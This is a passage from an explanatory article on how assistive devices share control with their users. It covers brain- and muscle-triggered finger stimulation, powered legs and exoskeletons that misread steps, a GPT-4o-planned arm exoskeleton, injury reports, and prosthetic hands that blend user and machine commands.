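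In interviews, some participants thought the stimulation came at random. Two estimated that it worked with them in 15% of trials, and another estimated 40%. Some enjoyed it when the stimulation matched their intention, but one tried to resist and felt "excluded from the decision to tap".

Gehrke and colleagues also propose using scalp recordings to identify unwanted movements, although only after the finger has already moved. About a fifth of a second after a movement began, the recordings showed a dip that researchers associate with surprise. The dip was deepest when the current moved passive participants and shallowest when they tapped unaided.

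### How Myo-Action speeds up a movement already begun

Myo-Action starts stimulating a muscle only after the user's own nerves have activated it. It can still speed up the movement because force lags behind the muscle's electrical signal. The fibres need time to start contracting and then to take up slack in the tendon and joint.

Electrical stimulation shortens this delay. Tanaka and colleagues cite an experiment in which it averaged 22.8 milliseconds in voluntary contractions and 9.7 in involuntary ones. In voluntary movement, the nervous system usually recruits small, slow muscle units first and adds larger, faster ones as it needs more force, which allows fine control but makes the force build gradually. Current through the skin activates both kinds together, so the force rises sooner. In one user's recordings, stimulation produced the force needed for a key press about 25 milliseconds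 sooner than voluntary effort did.

The electronics have to be very fast to keep that advantage. The brain-triggered system checks for a new signal every 100 milliseconds, which is four times as long as the potential gain. Myo-Action takes about 0.29 milliseconds from muscle signal to stimulation, with about 0.115 in the amplifier and 0.175 in the filtering and switching circuits. The stimulator runs continuously, sending its pulses into a dummy circuit until a signal arrives. Optical switches then redirect the pulses to the user's muscle for 40 milliseconds. To reduce false triggers, the software adjusts to background noise and waits for three detections in a row with a rising signal.

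Twelve people, with an average age of 24, tested whether Myo-Action made them react faster. They rested two fingers on a force sensor and pressed it as soon as a green light came on, completing ten valid trials with the device and ten without. Their average reaction time was 175.3 milliseconds with the device and 198.6 without it, a reduction of about 23 milliseconds.

### What happens when the light is red

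The same 12 people then did a go/no-go task, in which they had to press as quickly as possible if the light was green and keep still if it was red. They did ten trials of each kind with Myo-Action, in random order, and the same number with a version of Preemptive Action that always delivered the current. The researchers set Preemptive Action's timer to give about the same acceleration as Myo-Action, which meant starting the current an average of 179 milliseconds after the light. The researchers also varied which device people used first.

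After each trial, participants rated how much they felt in control of their action, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("complete").

| Result | Myo-Action | Timed stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Average agency, green light | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Average agency, red light | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Average reaction time, green light | 242 milliseconds | 232 milliseconds |
| Trials with the correct response | 89.2% | 50.4% |

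The differences in agency were significant for both lights. Participants responded faster with either device than in their unaided practice trials, which averaged 258 milliseconds. Timed stimulation was about 10 milliseconds faster than Myo-Action, a small but significant difference, because Myo-Action waited for the user's muscle.

Green-light trials alone cannot show whether a device defers to its user. The person already wants to press, so a well-set timer can produce the right movement without any information about what they want. On red-light trials, the timer's action conflicts with the person's decision. Timed stimulation was right in about half of all trials because it triggered a press every time and participants rarely managed to resist it. Myo-Action usually did nothing when its user did nothing, which is much better evidence of deference than a high agency rating for a movement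 the user wanted anyway.

Participants' comments were consistent with this. One said of Myo-Action, "there's no stimulation if you don't want it". With timed stimulation, eight said the system took away their agency in red-light trials. Three lost interest in the task, including one who let the hand go loose because the current was going to come anyway, which an observer could mistake for agreement.

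Participants using Myo-Action still responded incorrectly in 10.8% of trials, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to false activations. They also report an F1 score of 0.95 for the device's detection of intent. Over 240 trials, however, 10.8% is about 26 mistakes, while an F1 score of 0.95 implies about 12 wrong detections. Some of the remaining mistakes may have been ordinary slips, in which participants started to press at the red light or reacted too late to the green one. The results do not include an error rate for the unaided practice trials, which would have helped separate people's own mistakes from the device's.

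The F1 score also relies on participants to report whether they felt stimulation when they intended not to react, or felt none when they intended to react. Someone who twitched at the red light and then felt the finger press might blame either the device or themselves for the mistake.

Tanaka and colleagues studied one simple finger movement in healthy people and have not tested movements that use several muscles. Clinics already use muscle signals to trigger stimulation in rehabilitation, mainly to reinforce a patient's effort. But no-go trials would be harder for someone with spasticity, whose muscle may be active without any decision to move.

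### Changing one's mind after the signal appears

In a no-go trial, people know from the start that they should not move. It is harder for these devices to handle a person who starts preparing a movement and then decides against it.

Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested this case with the red-light game described earlier. The readiness potential starts so early that their limit of about 200 milliseconds may leave people most of a second to call off an action their brain is already preparing. The other estimate, 130 milliseconds, would leave them slightly longer.

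The researchers checked whether the early detections were false alarms, with no real movement for the player to cancel. In 40% of trials in the later stages, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement the player then made. In trials where the light turned red and the player showed no sign of moving, a separate brain rhythm showed signs of movement preparation, but not when the light had changed at random. At least some of the players had therefore been preparing to move and had stopped. If the computer had stimulated their muscles instead of changing the light, it would have forced a movement they were still able to cancel.

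Gehrke and colleagues cite a later experiment by Schultze-Kraft's group in which people tried to make voluntary movements with as small a readiness potential as possible. They could not suppress it, even with feedback after each attempt. Because people cannot withhold the signal, it is attractive for a detector but hard to treat as consent.

The signal may also reflect only some kinds of decisions. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential appears before arbitrary choices, such as when to move a finger, but not before more deliberate ones. If so, a device trained on spontaneous taps may work worst for the decisions people have thought about and care about most.

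Acting early can still be worthwhile when delay is dangerous. The Berlin group describes a driving simulator study in which 18 people had to brake suddenly behind another car. The researchers estimated that detecting the intention to brake from brain and muscle signals, together with pedal movements, could save about 130 milliseconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, that would shorten the stopping distance by 3.66 metres. But a driver who starts preparing to brake may then see that steering around the obstacle would be safer.

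Muscle activity is closer to the movement, but the stop-signal experiments mentioned earlier suggest that people can still stop after it begins. Tanaka and colleagues, by contrast, treat its onset as a sign that the user has already committed to moving. In *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, which tested ten people, the muscle had already produced a burst of activity in 53% of successful stops. These bursts were on average 48% smaller than those in trials that ended with a key press. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* accordingly places the point of no return at a certain level of muscle activity, not at its onset.

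Myo-Action might respond to such a burst of muscle activity by completing the press. Its go/no-go experiment could not test this, because the light never changed from green to red after the participant had started to react. Once the current starts, the user has little chance to withdraw. *Partial response electromyography as a marker of action stopping* cites an experiment in which muscle activity took 165 milliseconds to return to its resting level after a stop signal, about four times as long as Myo-Action's burst of stimulation.

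A higher threshold could exclude some of these small bursts, but the device would have to wait for the muscle signal to grow. The device gains only about 25 milliseconds, so even a short wait could remove much of the benefit. A lower threshold makes the device faster but also more likely to finish movements the user is trying to cancel.

Myo-Action also has a touch button that turns muscle triggering on and off. Pressing it expresses consent more clearly than a muscle signal does, because the user presses it deliberately and has time to reconsider. But the press permits triggering for a whole period of use, while the muscle signal selects each movement within that period. A user may give this general permission despite occasional unwanted key presses in a video game, but would need to know about such errors before using the device with a power tool.

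## Exoskeletons and powered legs that misread the next step

People don't command each step they take, so a powered leg's software infers the next step from the last one, using joint sensors, motion sensors on the limb and sometimes EMG. If the software is wrong while the wearer is standing on the leg, the knee can bend at the wrong moment and the wearer can fall before they have time to stop it.

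### How a leg chooses its assistance

Most controllers work in three stages. Software first classifies the activity, for example as level walking, climbing stairs or sitting down. It then estimates the phase of the step, such as whether the heel has just landed or the foot is swinging forward. Finally, a motor applies the torque (turning force) that the designers chose for that activity and phase.

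The artificial knee that Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) tested in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* shows why the label matters. Its motor imitates a spring and a damper, so the torque *τ* is roughly:

*τ* = *k*(*θ*₀ − *θ*) − *bω*

Here *θ* is the knee's angle and *ω* is its speed of rotation. The stiffness *k*, the damping *b* and the spring's resting angle *θ*₀ have different values for each activity and for each of five phases of the step. When the label changes, these values change too, so a knee at the same angle may suddenly push harder or give way.

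Some prostheses let the wearer choose the activity with a key fob or an extra body movement. These are explicit commands, but Zhang and colleagues call them cumbersome and sometimes unreliable. The review *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* suggests that many commercial devices keep manual switching for safety. If a leg wrongly switches from level walking to descending stairs, its wearer could lose their balance.

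Automatic recognition spares the wearer this work. Another review, *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, reports accuracies of 75% to 99% for systems that use EMG. Even at 99%, a leg that classified every step would misread about one in a hundred. The most common error is confusing ramps with level ground, which is often mild because the two movements are similar. According to *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, some commercial prostheses have no separate ramp setting.

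A correct label can also come too late. In *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton*, the software took 300 to 1,000 milliseconds on average to recognize a change of activity, depending on the type of change, so a wearer could begin a new kind of step with assistance meant for the previous one. Errors during such changes can be especially dangerous, as at the top of a staircase. But *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* points out that errors during steady walking are harder for the wearer to anticipate.

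### Errors imposed on purpose

Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang programmed recognition errors into a powered knee to study how they affect the wearer, which accuracy figures do not show. Five able-bodied people, using an adaptor, and two people with above-knee amputations walked with the device. The team imposed four types of error, varying how long each lasted and when in the step it occurred, according to NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (2014).

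The wearers didn't notice some of the errors, particularly brief ones and those that came while the leg carried no weight. Errors were more noticeable when they lasted longer or came while the wearer was standing on the leg. The most disruptive ones also caused a large change in mechanical work, the energy that the motor adds to the knee or absorbs from it:

*W* = ∫ *τω* d*t*

The researchers compared this quantity with its value in a step without the error. It captures more than peak torque does, because a strong push has little effect on the work if it is very brief or the joint barely moves.

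Zhang and colleagues proposed judging recognition software by its "critical errors", meaning those that threaten safe and confident walking. By this measure, a less accurate classifier could rank higher. One that makes five errors in a hundred steps, all while the foot is in the air, may be better than one that makes two while the leg bears full body weight.

In the 2015 experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested when the leg should switch if the new label is correct. Five able-bodied people and two amputees again wore a powered knee, this time walking between level ground and an 8-degree ramp. The experimenters triggered the switch at one of ten points, spread over the step before the artificial foot reached the new surface and the step after. After at least ten hours of practice, each participant completed 120 trials in a safety harness.

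The switch disturbed nobody's balance when it happened within a window of about three or four phases. For the able-bodied participants, this window ran from the end of the artificial leg's last stance on the old surface to its first contact with the new one. Switches outside the window made some people feel unstable, although everyone completed every transition without stopping.

In one trial, an amputee stepped from the ramp onto level ground, and the powered leg switched walking modes late, while it was bearing all his weight. The knee bent too far, and about 400 milliseconds after the switch, his body's rotation went outside its normal range. That is longer than a simple reaction time, so he might have noticed the problem, but doing so would not have straightened the knee.

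Participants also reported instability in some trials where the body measurements stayed within the normal range. Zhang and colleagues considered these reports more relevant in the clinic, because a leg that feels unsafe may lower its wearer's confidence even if it never causes a fall.

The results suggest a simple safeguard, which is to block the software from changing activity during phases when the change would alter the knee's mechanical work too much. This would prevent some false alarms from affecting the knee, even if the software couldn't identify them as false. But wearers would face a delay when the software detected a real change just after a blocked phase began.

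The experiment did not include stairs, where Zhang and colleagues expect a mistimed switch to be more likely to trip someone. It tested only two amputees, both trained and wearing a harness, so it also provides little evidence about how often such errors would cause falls at home.

### Estimating effort instead of naming the activity

People make many movements that fit no category, such as shuffling around a kitchen or stopping suddenly to look at something. Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues (2024), in *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation*, do without activity labels. Their software continuously estimates the joint moment, the turning effect the wearer's own body produces at the hip or knee. The exoskeleton then adds a fraction of that moment.

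A later controller of this kind, which An, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics*, uses the following rule:

*τ*ₑₓₒ(*t*) = *F*{*K* × *τ*ₑₛₜ(*t* − *D*)}

The software takes the estimated joint moment from a fraction of a second earlier, scales it down and smooths the result with a filter. Molinaro and colleagues scaled it to 20% with a delay of 100 milliseconds at the hip, and to 15% with a delay of 50 milliseconds at the knee.

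Fifteen healthy people performed 28 activities in a laboratory that measured their joint moments with cameras and force plates. The team trained the final estimator on 19 of the activities, then tested it on ten people without calibrating it to any of them. Its estimates had an average R² of 0.83 across all 28 activities, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The researchers compared the new estimator with an idealized version of the older method that always had the correct activity and phase. The new estimator was still more accurate overall. One reason is that an activity label omits much of what the body is doing. Someone who leans left during a squat loads the left leg more, but the label is still "squat".

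With the motors on, participants used 5.3% to 19.7% less effort than with the motors off, depending on the task and whether researchers measured energy use or work at the joints. But walking on level ground took 8% more energy with the exoskeleton than without it, probably because of the device's weight.

Molinaro and colleagues write that their approach gives control back to the user. It does, in the sense that wearers can turn, stop or step sideways without waiting for the software to classify the movement. But the software estimates what the body is doing, which can differ from what the person wants. If a spasm moved the leg, the software might treat it as effort and add to it. The method also offers little to someone who cannot begin a movement, because the motors have no effort to amplify.

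The estimates were much worse for some unfamiliar movements. Three people tried eight new tasks, including burpees and an imitation basketball lay-up, and R² fell as low as 0.24 at the hip and 0.32 at the knee. The assistance still generally pushed in the right direction, but its strength and timing were less accurate.

A torque limit reduces the harm from such errors. The motors could apply at most 15 newton-metres in either direction at each joint, a range of 30, while a 70-kilogram person's natural joint moments would span about 140 to 280 in most of the activities. A healthy wearer can probably resist a wrong push of that size, but motors this limited could not hold up someone whose legs cannot support them.

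Newer work also shows that an accurate estimate does not guarantee useful help. An and colleagues tested a hip exoskeleton on eight healthy adults, with delays from 40 to 320 milliseconds. Compared with wearing the device unpowered, assistance reduced energy use by 9.75% on average on level ground and 7.20% uphill. Downhill, energy use rose by 1.23%, and none of the delays produced a significant benefit. The legs do much of their downhill work by braking the body, but this controller mainly helps them push.

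The downhill estimates were fairly accurate, with an R² of 0.86, so misreading the wearer is an unlikely explanation. The controller followed the wearer's effort but still gave the wrong kind of help. An and colleagues trained a separate estimator for each slope, so the experiment did not test whether one model could work on all three.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the laboratory data these controllers need. *Design and Validation of a Robotic Knee Exoskeleton* (2026) trains its estimator on simulated walking, using only the knee angle and the rotation speeds of the thigh and shin. *Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations* (2026) trains the controller itself in simulation. *A Unified Kinematic Representation Enables Reusable Biological Joint Moment Estimation* (2026) trains one estimator on public data and applies it to different devices.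 The estimator reached an R² of 0.79 on data from a hip exoskeleton, but only 0.62 on data from a knee exoskeleton. Such methods would make exoskeletons easier to build, but a controller trained without data from its own device needs a way to detect when its estimate is poor.

### Why switching off can cause a fall

The safe response to an error in a powered leg depends on the phase of the step, which the software may have got wrong. If the knee goes slack while it carries the wearer's weight, it can buckle, and if it locks while the foot swings forward, the toe can catch on the ground. Turning off the current is usually a reasonable safe state for a device that moves one finger, but a leg has to support the body.

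*Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* lists nine risks that the US Food and Drug Administration identified for powered exoskeletons. One is a malfunction that makes the device operate unexpectedly, such as unintended movement or stopping.

In *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control*, a hip exoskeleton mistimed its assistance in fewer than 1% of steps. Wearers barely felt it when the backward push on the thigh ended too early or too late. The largest disturbance came when the forward pull they had grown used to arrived late or not at all, which caused a mild misstep even in healthy people.

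Some devices switch themselves off when the wearer makes an unfamiliar movement. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on walking and jogging data to estimate the phase of the step. The estimates tend to be close together for familiar movements and to diverge for others. The software calculates the variance of the seven estimates for each leg and averages the two figures. If the average exceeds a threshold, the motors let out their cables so that the ankles can move freely.

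In a test on recorded movements, the system misclassified about 4% of familiar movement and about 4% of unfamiliar movement. Some of the unfamiliar movements it missed were on stairs, where the rhythm resembles walking. Mistaking familiar movement for unfamiliar matters too. Tourk and colleagues cite research in which people trusted an exoskeleton less after it unexpectedly withheld assistance on 2% to 5% of steps.

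The team then tried the device outdoors with three new people, who climbed stairs, sat on benches, jogged and stepped off kerbs. It performed nearly as well as on the recordings, with an F1 score of 89.3%. The software smooths half a second of data to avoid reacting to brief spikes, but this adds about a quarter of a second to its response time. An ankle motor could push at the wrong time during that delay.

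Tourk and colleagues acknowledge that disengaging is not safe for everyone, particularly people who depend on the assistance. They showed that the device can detect unfamiliar movements, but they did not measure near-falls and so did not establish that disengaging prevents injuries. A healthy wearer's own ankle muscles can take over when the device disengages, but someone with a paralysed leg would need a different response.

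Engineers have several options, each with its own cost to the wearer:

| Response | When it helps | What it costs the wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Let the joint move freely | The foot is in the air, or the wearer can stand unaided | No support if the leg is carrying weight |
| Release the joint slowly, with damping | The wearer needs to sink gradually onto a seat or the ground | A swinging foot may move too slowly to clear the ground |
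| Return to a stiff standing position | Both feet are on the ground | The wearer may trip in mid-step and cannot sit down |
| Limit the torque at all times | The wearer is strong enough to resist a wrong push | Less help, and perhaps too little for someone with paralysis |
| Block a change of activity until a safe phase | The wearer is moving onto a ramp or other new surface | A correct change may come late |

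Another option is a backdrivable joint, which the wearer can turn by pushing against the motor. This lets them override the device without finding a button, and a power failure is less likely to lock the leg. Backdrivable joints usually require low gearing, so they need a larger motor or provide less torque. A backdrivable knee also cannot hold up a paralysed leg once the power is off, unless it has a separate brake or damper.

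An exoskeleton can hinder its wearer even when it makes no error. *Efficacy of stumble recovery assistance in a knee exoskeleton* warns that the device's weight, stiff joints or restrictive control may make it harder to recover from an ordinary trip. In that pilot study, a burst of torque that bent and then straightened the knee helped healthy people recover. During a stumble, the safest device may be one that acts more strongly, before the wearer could ask for help.

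If someone presses the stop button in mid-step, the device could cancel the next step at once but keep supporting the knee until the other foot lands. This follows the wearer's decision to stop walking but briefly overrides the request to cut the power. The delay needs a firm limit, and the wearer should know about it in advance. Otherwise a device waiting for a safe moment would feel the same as one that had ignored the command.

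### A language model that hands the arm back

An arm exoskeleton is easier to release because the wearer isn't standing on it. *A Semantic-Aware Framework for Safe and Intent-Integrative Assistance in Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a system that helps people move household objects. The system has no camera, so GPT-4o infers an object's properties from a written description of the task, then chooses how stiffly and how fast the exoskeleton should move. For example, a dumbbell needs strong support, and a cup of hot liquid needs slow movement.

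The wearer picks up the object themselves while the exoskeleton is in "transparent" mode, in which the motors offset the device's own weight and friction so that the arm can move almost freely. The wearer then deliberately tenses a muscle to confirm a firm grip, and the exoskeleton helps carry the object to a preset position, such as near the mouth or chest. The wearer therefore chooses both the object and when assistance starts.

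To detect a mismatch, Chen and colleagues recorded joint positions, speeds and forces while two healthy men moved freely in transparent mode. A diffusion model, a type of neural network that learns to remove noise from data, learned what these recordings look like. During assistance it adds noise to the current readings, *x*, and reconstructs them as *x̂*. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the two:

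*s* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

A high score means the interaction no longer resembles free movement. While the score is low, the software keeps it low by adjusting the planned path, a compromise between the plan and the wearer's movement. If the score passes 0.5, the exoskeleton returns to transparent mode and GPT-4o makes a new plan.

Releasing the arm first is a sensible way to use a slow language model, because the wearer regains control without waiting for the new plan. A delay like the Chicago muscle stimulator's 23.6 seconds would then be inconvenient but would not prolong an unwanted movement.

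The researchers tested the mechanism by having a water bottle drop while the exoskeleton was helping to carry it. The score rose, the motors released the arm and the wearer picked up the bottle again. This tested the response to a failed plan, but not to a change of mind. A wearer who decided halfway that they didn't want a drink would have to disturb the movement enough to raise the score. As with the Chicago stimulator, a person with a weak arm might be unable to do so.

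Transparent mode also works better when the wearer's hand is empty. If they were holding a dumbbell, releasing the arm would leave them to support the whole weight. In planning, Chen and colleagues similarly count it as an error if GPT-4o stops assistance after encountering a heavy or dangerous object when the exoskeleton should have kept supporting the arm.

In a test of the planning on 195 household items, most of GPT-4o's mistakes were too cautious, such as moving a cereal box slowly. With step-by-step reasoning, it identified all the dangerous items. These results concern the properties of objects, though. A model can choose the right speed for moving a cup of hot tea that the wearer no longer wants.

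### What injury reports show

Reports of harm from medical exoskeletons are few. The database of the FDA, the US regulator, lists two adverse-event reports in 2021, two in 2022, one in 2023 and six each in 2024 and 2025. *PSUR Report*, a commercial tally of FDA data, counts 12 injury reports, no deaths and one recall between July 2024 and June 2026. These figures cover prescription devices for people with weak or paralysed legs, not exoskeletons sold to healthy walkers. The increase could come from wider use or better reporting, and nobody can calculate an injury rate without knowing how many hours people spent walking in the devices.

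*Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, a clinical trial, followed people with spinal cord injuries through 242 sessions with the ABLE exoskeleton. Assessors attributed eight of the 81 adverse events to the device. None was serious, and nobody fell or broke a bone.

People can be hurt in an exoskeleton without falling. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomized trial, two people had fractures related to the device when they first stood and stepped in it, although neither had fallen. The researchers suspected that both already had undiagnosed heel fractures. They added foot X-rays to the screening and saw no more device-related fractures. Many people with paralysis have little feeling in their legs, so they may feel no pain to warn them to stop.

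Some falls are caused by the controller. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* reviews a study in which programming errors caused two participants to fall a total of three times. An overhead tether caught the participants. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found only one study that reported falls, and says programming errors caused one of them as a patient moved between sitting and standing. The two reviews may be describing the same study, but their accounts differ.

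The second review also found that only 36 of 87 studies gave any information about adverse effects, so the lack of reported falls is weak evidence that none happened. Participants in the first review's studies had a tether or someone close by to catch them. A misread step that would have caused a fall at home might have been recorded there as a brief loss of balance, or not at all. To identify these cases, investigators would need to know what the wearer was trying to do, which activity the software had selected and whether the leg was carrying weight at the time.

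## A prosthetic hand that shares the grasp with its user

The user of a prosthetic hand begins most grasps deliberately, so controlling the hand requires less guesswork about intent than controlling a powered leg. Maintaining the grasp is harder, because with ordinary muscle control the user has to keep signalling "hold" for as long as they want to hold the object.

Most commercial prosthetic hands read only one or two electrodes on the forearm, according to *Autonomous slip control inspired by human physiology for improved shared control strategy*. Users switch between grips with unintuitive codes, such as tensing opposing muscles together. They get little sense of touch from the hand, so they judge grip strength by watching and listening. The muscle signals are also noisy. When Zhuang, Sommer and colleagues (2019) decoded the finger movements of three amputees in *Shared human-robot proportional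 control of a dexterous myoelectric prosthesis*, one person's virtual thumb bent too far whenever other fingers moved.

All this takes concentration. In Michigan Public's *Amputees often feel disconnected from their bionic hands* (2025), the University of Utah engineer Marshall Trout points out that people with an intact hand don't have to focus on it this way. In KSL's *University of Utah engineers build bionic hand with an AI brain*, he estimates that perhaps 20% to 50% of people who get bionic hands stop using them, partly because using them takes too much thought.

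### The Utah hand

Trout, Jacob George and colleagues published a study in *Nature Communications* in December 2025 in which software takes over part of the grasp. They fitted a commercial hand with fingertips that sense pressure and use light to detect nearby objects. The fingertips can register a falling cotton ball, according to the University of Utah's *U engineers give a bionic hand a mind of its own*. A neural network uses the readings to calculate how far each finger should move to touch the object. Because each finger has its own sensor, the fingers can stop at different angles around an uneven shape.

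*Shared-Control Decreases the Physical and Cognitive Demands of Maintaining a Secure Grip*, an earlier paper by the same team (Trout, Hansen and colleagues), explains the method in more detail for a version that moved only the thumb. The team trained the network by repeatedly moving the thumb towards a cube, a cylinder and a cone until it made contact. From the moment of contact, they could work out how far away the object had been at each earlier point. In use, the software adds the estimated distance to the thumb's current position to get a target position.

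The user's part of the command comes from EMG. The software decodes the EMG signal with a modified Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity by combining noisy measurements with a prediction from the previous estimate. *Intuitive Neuromyoelectric Control of a Dexterous Bionic Arm* (George, 2019) reports that training the filter takes less than five minutes.

In the 2025 hand, a tiny twitch in a muscle that flexes the hand is enough to activate the software's assistance. The user then controls how hard to grip while the software places the fingers, according to Amplitude's *Mind and Machine Share Control in Next-Gen Prosthesis*.

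Four people with amputations between the elbow and wrist tried the hand, as did people with intact limbs. The tasks included moving a fragile object, lifting a sheet of paper, carrying an egg between two plates and pretending to drink from a plastic cup. With shared control, the four amputees could grasp the cup and take a pretend sip "very reliably", Trout says. Without shared control, they "crushed it or dropped it every single time". The university reports that the grip was more secure and precise, took less mental effort and didn't need extensive practice. These are large gains on a task that many users can't do, but laboratory tests with four amputees cannot show how well the hand would work over months at home. Nature Asia (2025) also calls for long-term research with a broader group of users.

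To measure attention in the earlier experiment, the team had three people without amputations wear the hand on an adaptor and try to hold a cube for two minutes while pressing a button whenever a small motor on their collarbone buzzed. Slower responses suggest that the grip takes more attention. Participants took 0.719 seconds on average to respond with EMG alone and 0.444 seconds with shared control. They answered about 63% of the buzzes either way.

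These three people dropped the cube a median of three times per trial with EMG alone, and only once in all the trials with shared control. Their muscle activity also fell by about half with shared control, a stronger result than the 2025 study's finding of no increase in physical effort.

### What happens when the commands are averaged

The simplest way to combine two commands is a weighted average, known as linear blending:

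*u* = (1 − *a*)*u*ₕ + *a* *u*ₘ

Here *u* is the position sent to the motors, from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed). The user's command, decoded from the muscles, is *u*ₕ, and the machine's command, calculated from the sensors, is *u*ₘ. The weight *a* is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the user has full control) to 1 (the machine has full control).

Averaging works well when both commands serve the same goal. If the user's muscle signal specifies 0.5, the machine calculates 0.6 and *a* is 0.6, the hand closes to 0.56. An error of 0.1 in the muscle signal then moves the fingers by only 0.04.

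It works badly when the goals differ. Suppose the user wants to let go and commands 0, while the machine tries to secure the object and commands 1. With *a* at 0.6:

*u* = (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.6

The hand stays 60% closed, which matches neither command. For the user, this is close to a refusal, because if the fingers touch the object at 0.3, a hand at 0.6 is still gripping it firmly. In this example, the object comes free only if *a* falls below 0.3.

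Designers can reduce such conflicts by varying *a*. In an earlier study, *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, two people with tetraplegia moved a robot arm with brain signals. When the arm's movements suggested that the user wanted to interact with an object, the software helped position the hand as it approached. Both people moved objects more successfully with this help. But someone reaching past a cup for the sugar may make much the same movement as someone reaching for the cup.

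The earlier Utah hand used a different formula:

*u* = *u*ₘ + *u*ₕ(1 − *u*ₘ)

This is the linear rule with a machine command of "fully closed" and a weight equal to the machine's target, so the combined command never falls below that target. In one recording, the thumb touched the cube at 0.3. Suppose the machine's target is also 0.3 and a dip in the muscle signal lowers the user's command to 0.2. With EMG alone, the thumb would lose contact and the cube would fall, but the formula gives 0.44, so the hand keeps its grip.

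If the user's command falls to 0, the thumb stays at 0.3, resting against the cube. The user can tighten the grip, but no command between 0 and 1 can open the thumb past the machine's target. This prevents accidental drops, but it also stops the user from releasing the cube on purpose, so the hand needs a separate way to let go.

### A release command and its false alarms

Trout and colleagues added a switch that makes the software ignore the machine's command when the decoded signal shows the user trying to open the thumb past half of its extension range. This has the same effect as setting *a* to 0 in the linear rule, and in the example above the hand would open fully.

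Leaving shared control takes a firm effort, but the user returns to it by flexing just 1% of the way. This protects a full cup from small fluctuations in the signal. However, a slight tension soon after a release could restore shared control while the fingers are still near the object.

If noise reaches the threshold, the hand opens when the user wants to hold on. The Utah software reads the muscles 30 times a second, or 3,600 times in a two-minute hold. If only one reading in a thousand crossed the threshold by mistake, the hand would open wrongly three or four times per hold, about as often as participants dropped the object without help.

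The software could wait for ten such readings in a row, which would filter out isolated errors but delay every real release by about a third of a second. Errors would still get through more often than if the readings were independent, because the muscle signal is smoothed over 300 milliseconds and one burst of noise affects several readings.

There was only one drop in the shared-control trials, so false releases were evidently rare for these three people. But the task rewarded holding on, so a hand that never opened would have scored perfectly, and the researchers did not measure how quickly or reliably the participants could let go.

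The best threshold also depends on the object and the user. A false release matters more with an egg, and a missed release matters more with a hot pan. One amputee in the EPFL study had extensive nerve damage and struggled to control three of the virtual fingers. Such a user may find it hard to produce a firm, clear "open" signal.

Another option is to separate the release command from the muscles that control the grip. In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), a motion sensor detects a gesture that immediately reverses the hand's movement, opening it if it is closing and closing it if it is opening. Unlike the corrective signal in the hand brace, this override does not depend on EMG, so muscle noise cannot trigger it. But because the same gesture opens and closes the hand, a user who gestures to stop it closing, just as it begins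 to open by itself, would make it close again.

Starke, Weiner and colleagues let users of their semi-autonomous hand trigger, accept or reject the controller's decisions at any time. Users do this through a single EMG channel, which keeps the hand simple but exposes both acceptance and rejection to the same source of noise.

### When a slip is really a release

The EPFL hand follows the user's decoded finger positions until one segment of a finger touches an object. The software then takes control of that finger and bends it further to bring its other segments into contact. If the software's targets differ from the user's by more than 50 degrees in total across the finger's joints, the finger follows the user again.

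Zhuang and colleagues chose 50 degrees by trial and planned to replace the abrupt change with a gradual one. Without that fix, a user who tries to loosen a finger by 30 degrees gets no response, but if they keep opening it, the finger suddenly moves. That may be fine for dropping a bottle into a bin, but it would be awkward for setting a full glass down gently on a table.

The three amputees in the study used only a virtual hand. Shared control gave them more complete grasps and longer holds, and they could still release the object by relaxing. Four people without amputations then used a physical hand on a robot arm to move a bottle half full of water. Two of them did significantly better with shared control, while the other two already did well without it.

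In a harder task, they tilted the bottle as if to drink, which shifted the water and disturbed the grip. One person usually succeeded with automatic help after failing every time without it, but the other three showed no significant improvement. Automatic grasping seems to matter most to people whose muscle signals are hard to decode.

EPFL's *A smart artificial hand for amputees merges user and robotic control* gives the hand's reaction time as 400 milliseconds and suggests that it can steady an object before the brain perceives the slip. That seems doubtful for someone with an intact hand, since ordinary reaction times are shorter, but more plausible for a prosthesis user, who has to see or hear the object slipping.

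A commercial hand, the Ottobock SensorHand Speed, already reacted to slips by pressing harder with the thumb. The trouble with any such reflex is that the fingertips may register much the same thing when the user wants to let go:

| Situation | What the hand can sense | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| A wet glass starts to slide | The glass moves against the fingers | A tighter grip |
| Another person takes the glass | The glass moves against the fingers | To let go |
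| The user lowers the glass onto a table | The load on the fingers falls | To let go |
| The user's forearm tires | The glass is steady, but the muscle signal weakens | To keep holding |

A slip reflex would help with the wet glass, but during the handover it would tighten the grip just as the other person pulled. Only the user's own signal can distinguish the two cases, and the designs respond to that signal differently. In the EPFL experiments, relaxing released the object. The earlier Utah hand keeps hold of the object when the user relaxes, and the user must actively open the hand to release it. The EPFL design may drop a glass when the user gets tired, while the Utah hand may keep hold of one when the user's opening signal is too weak.

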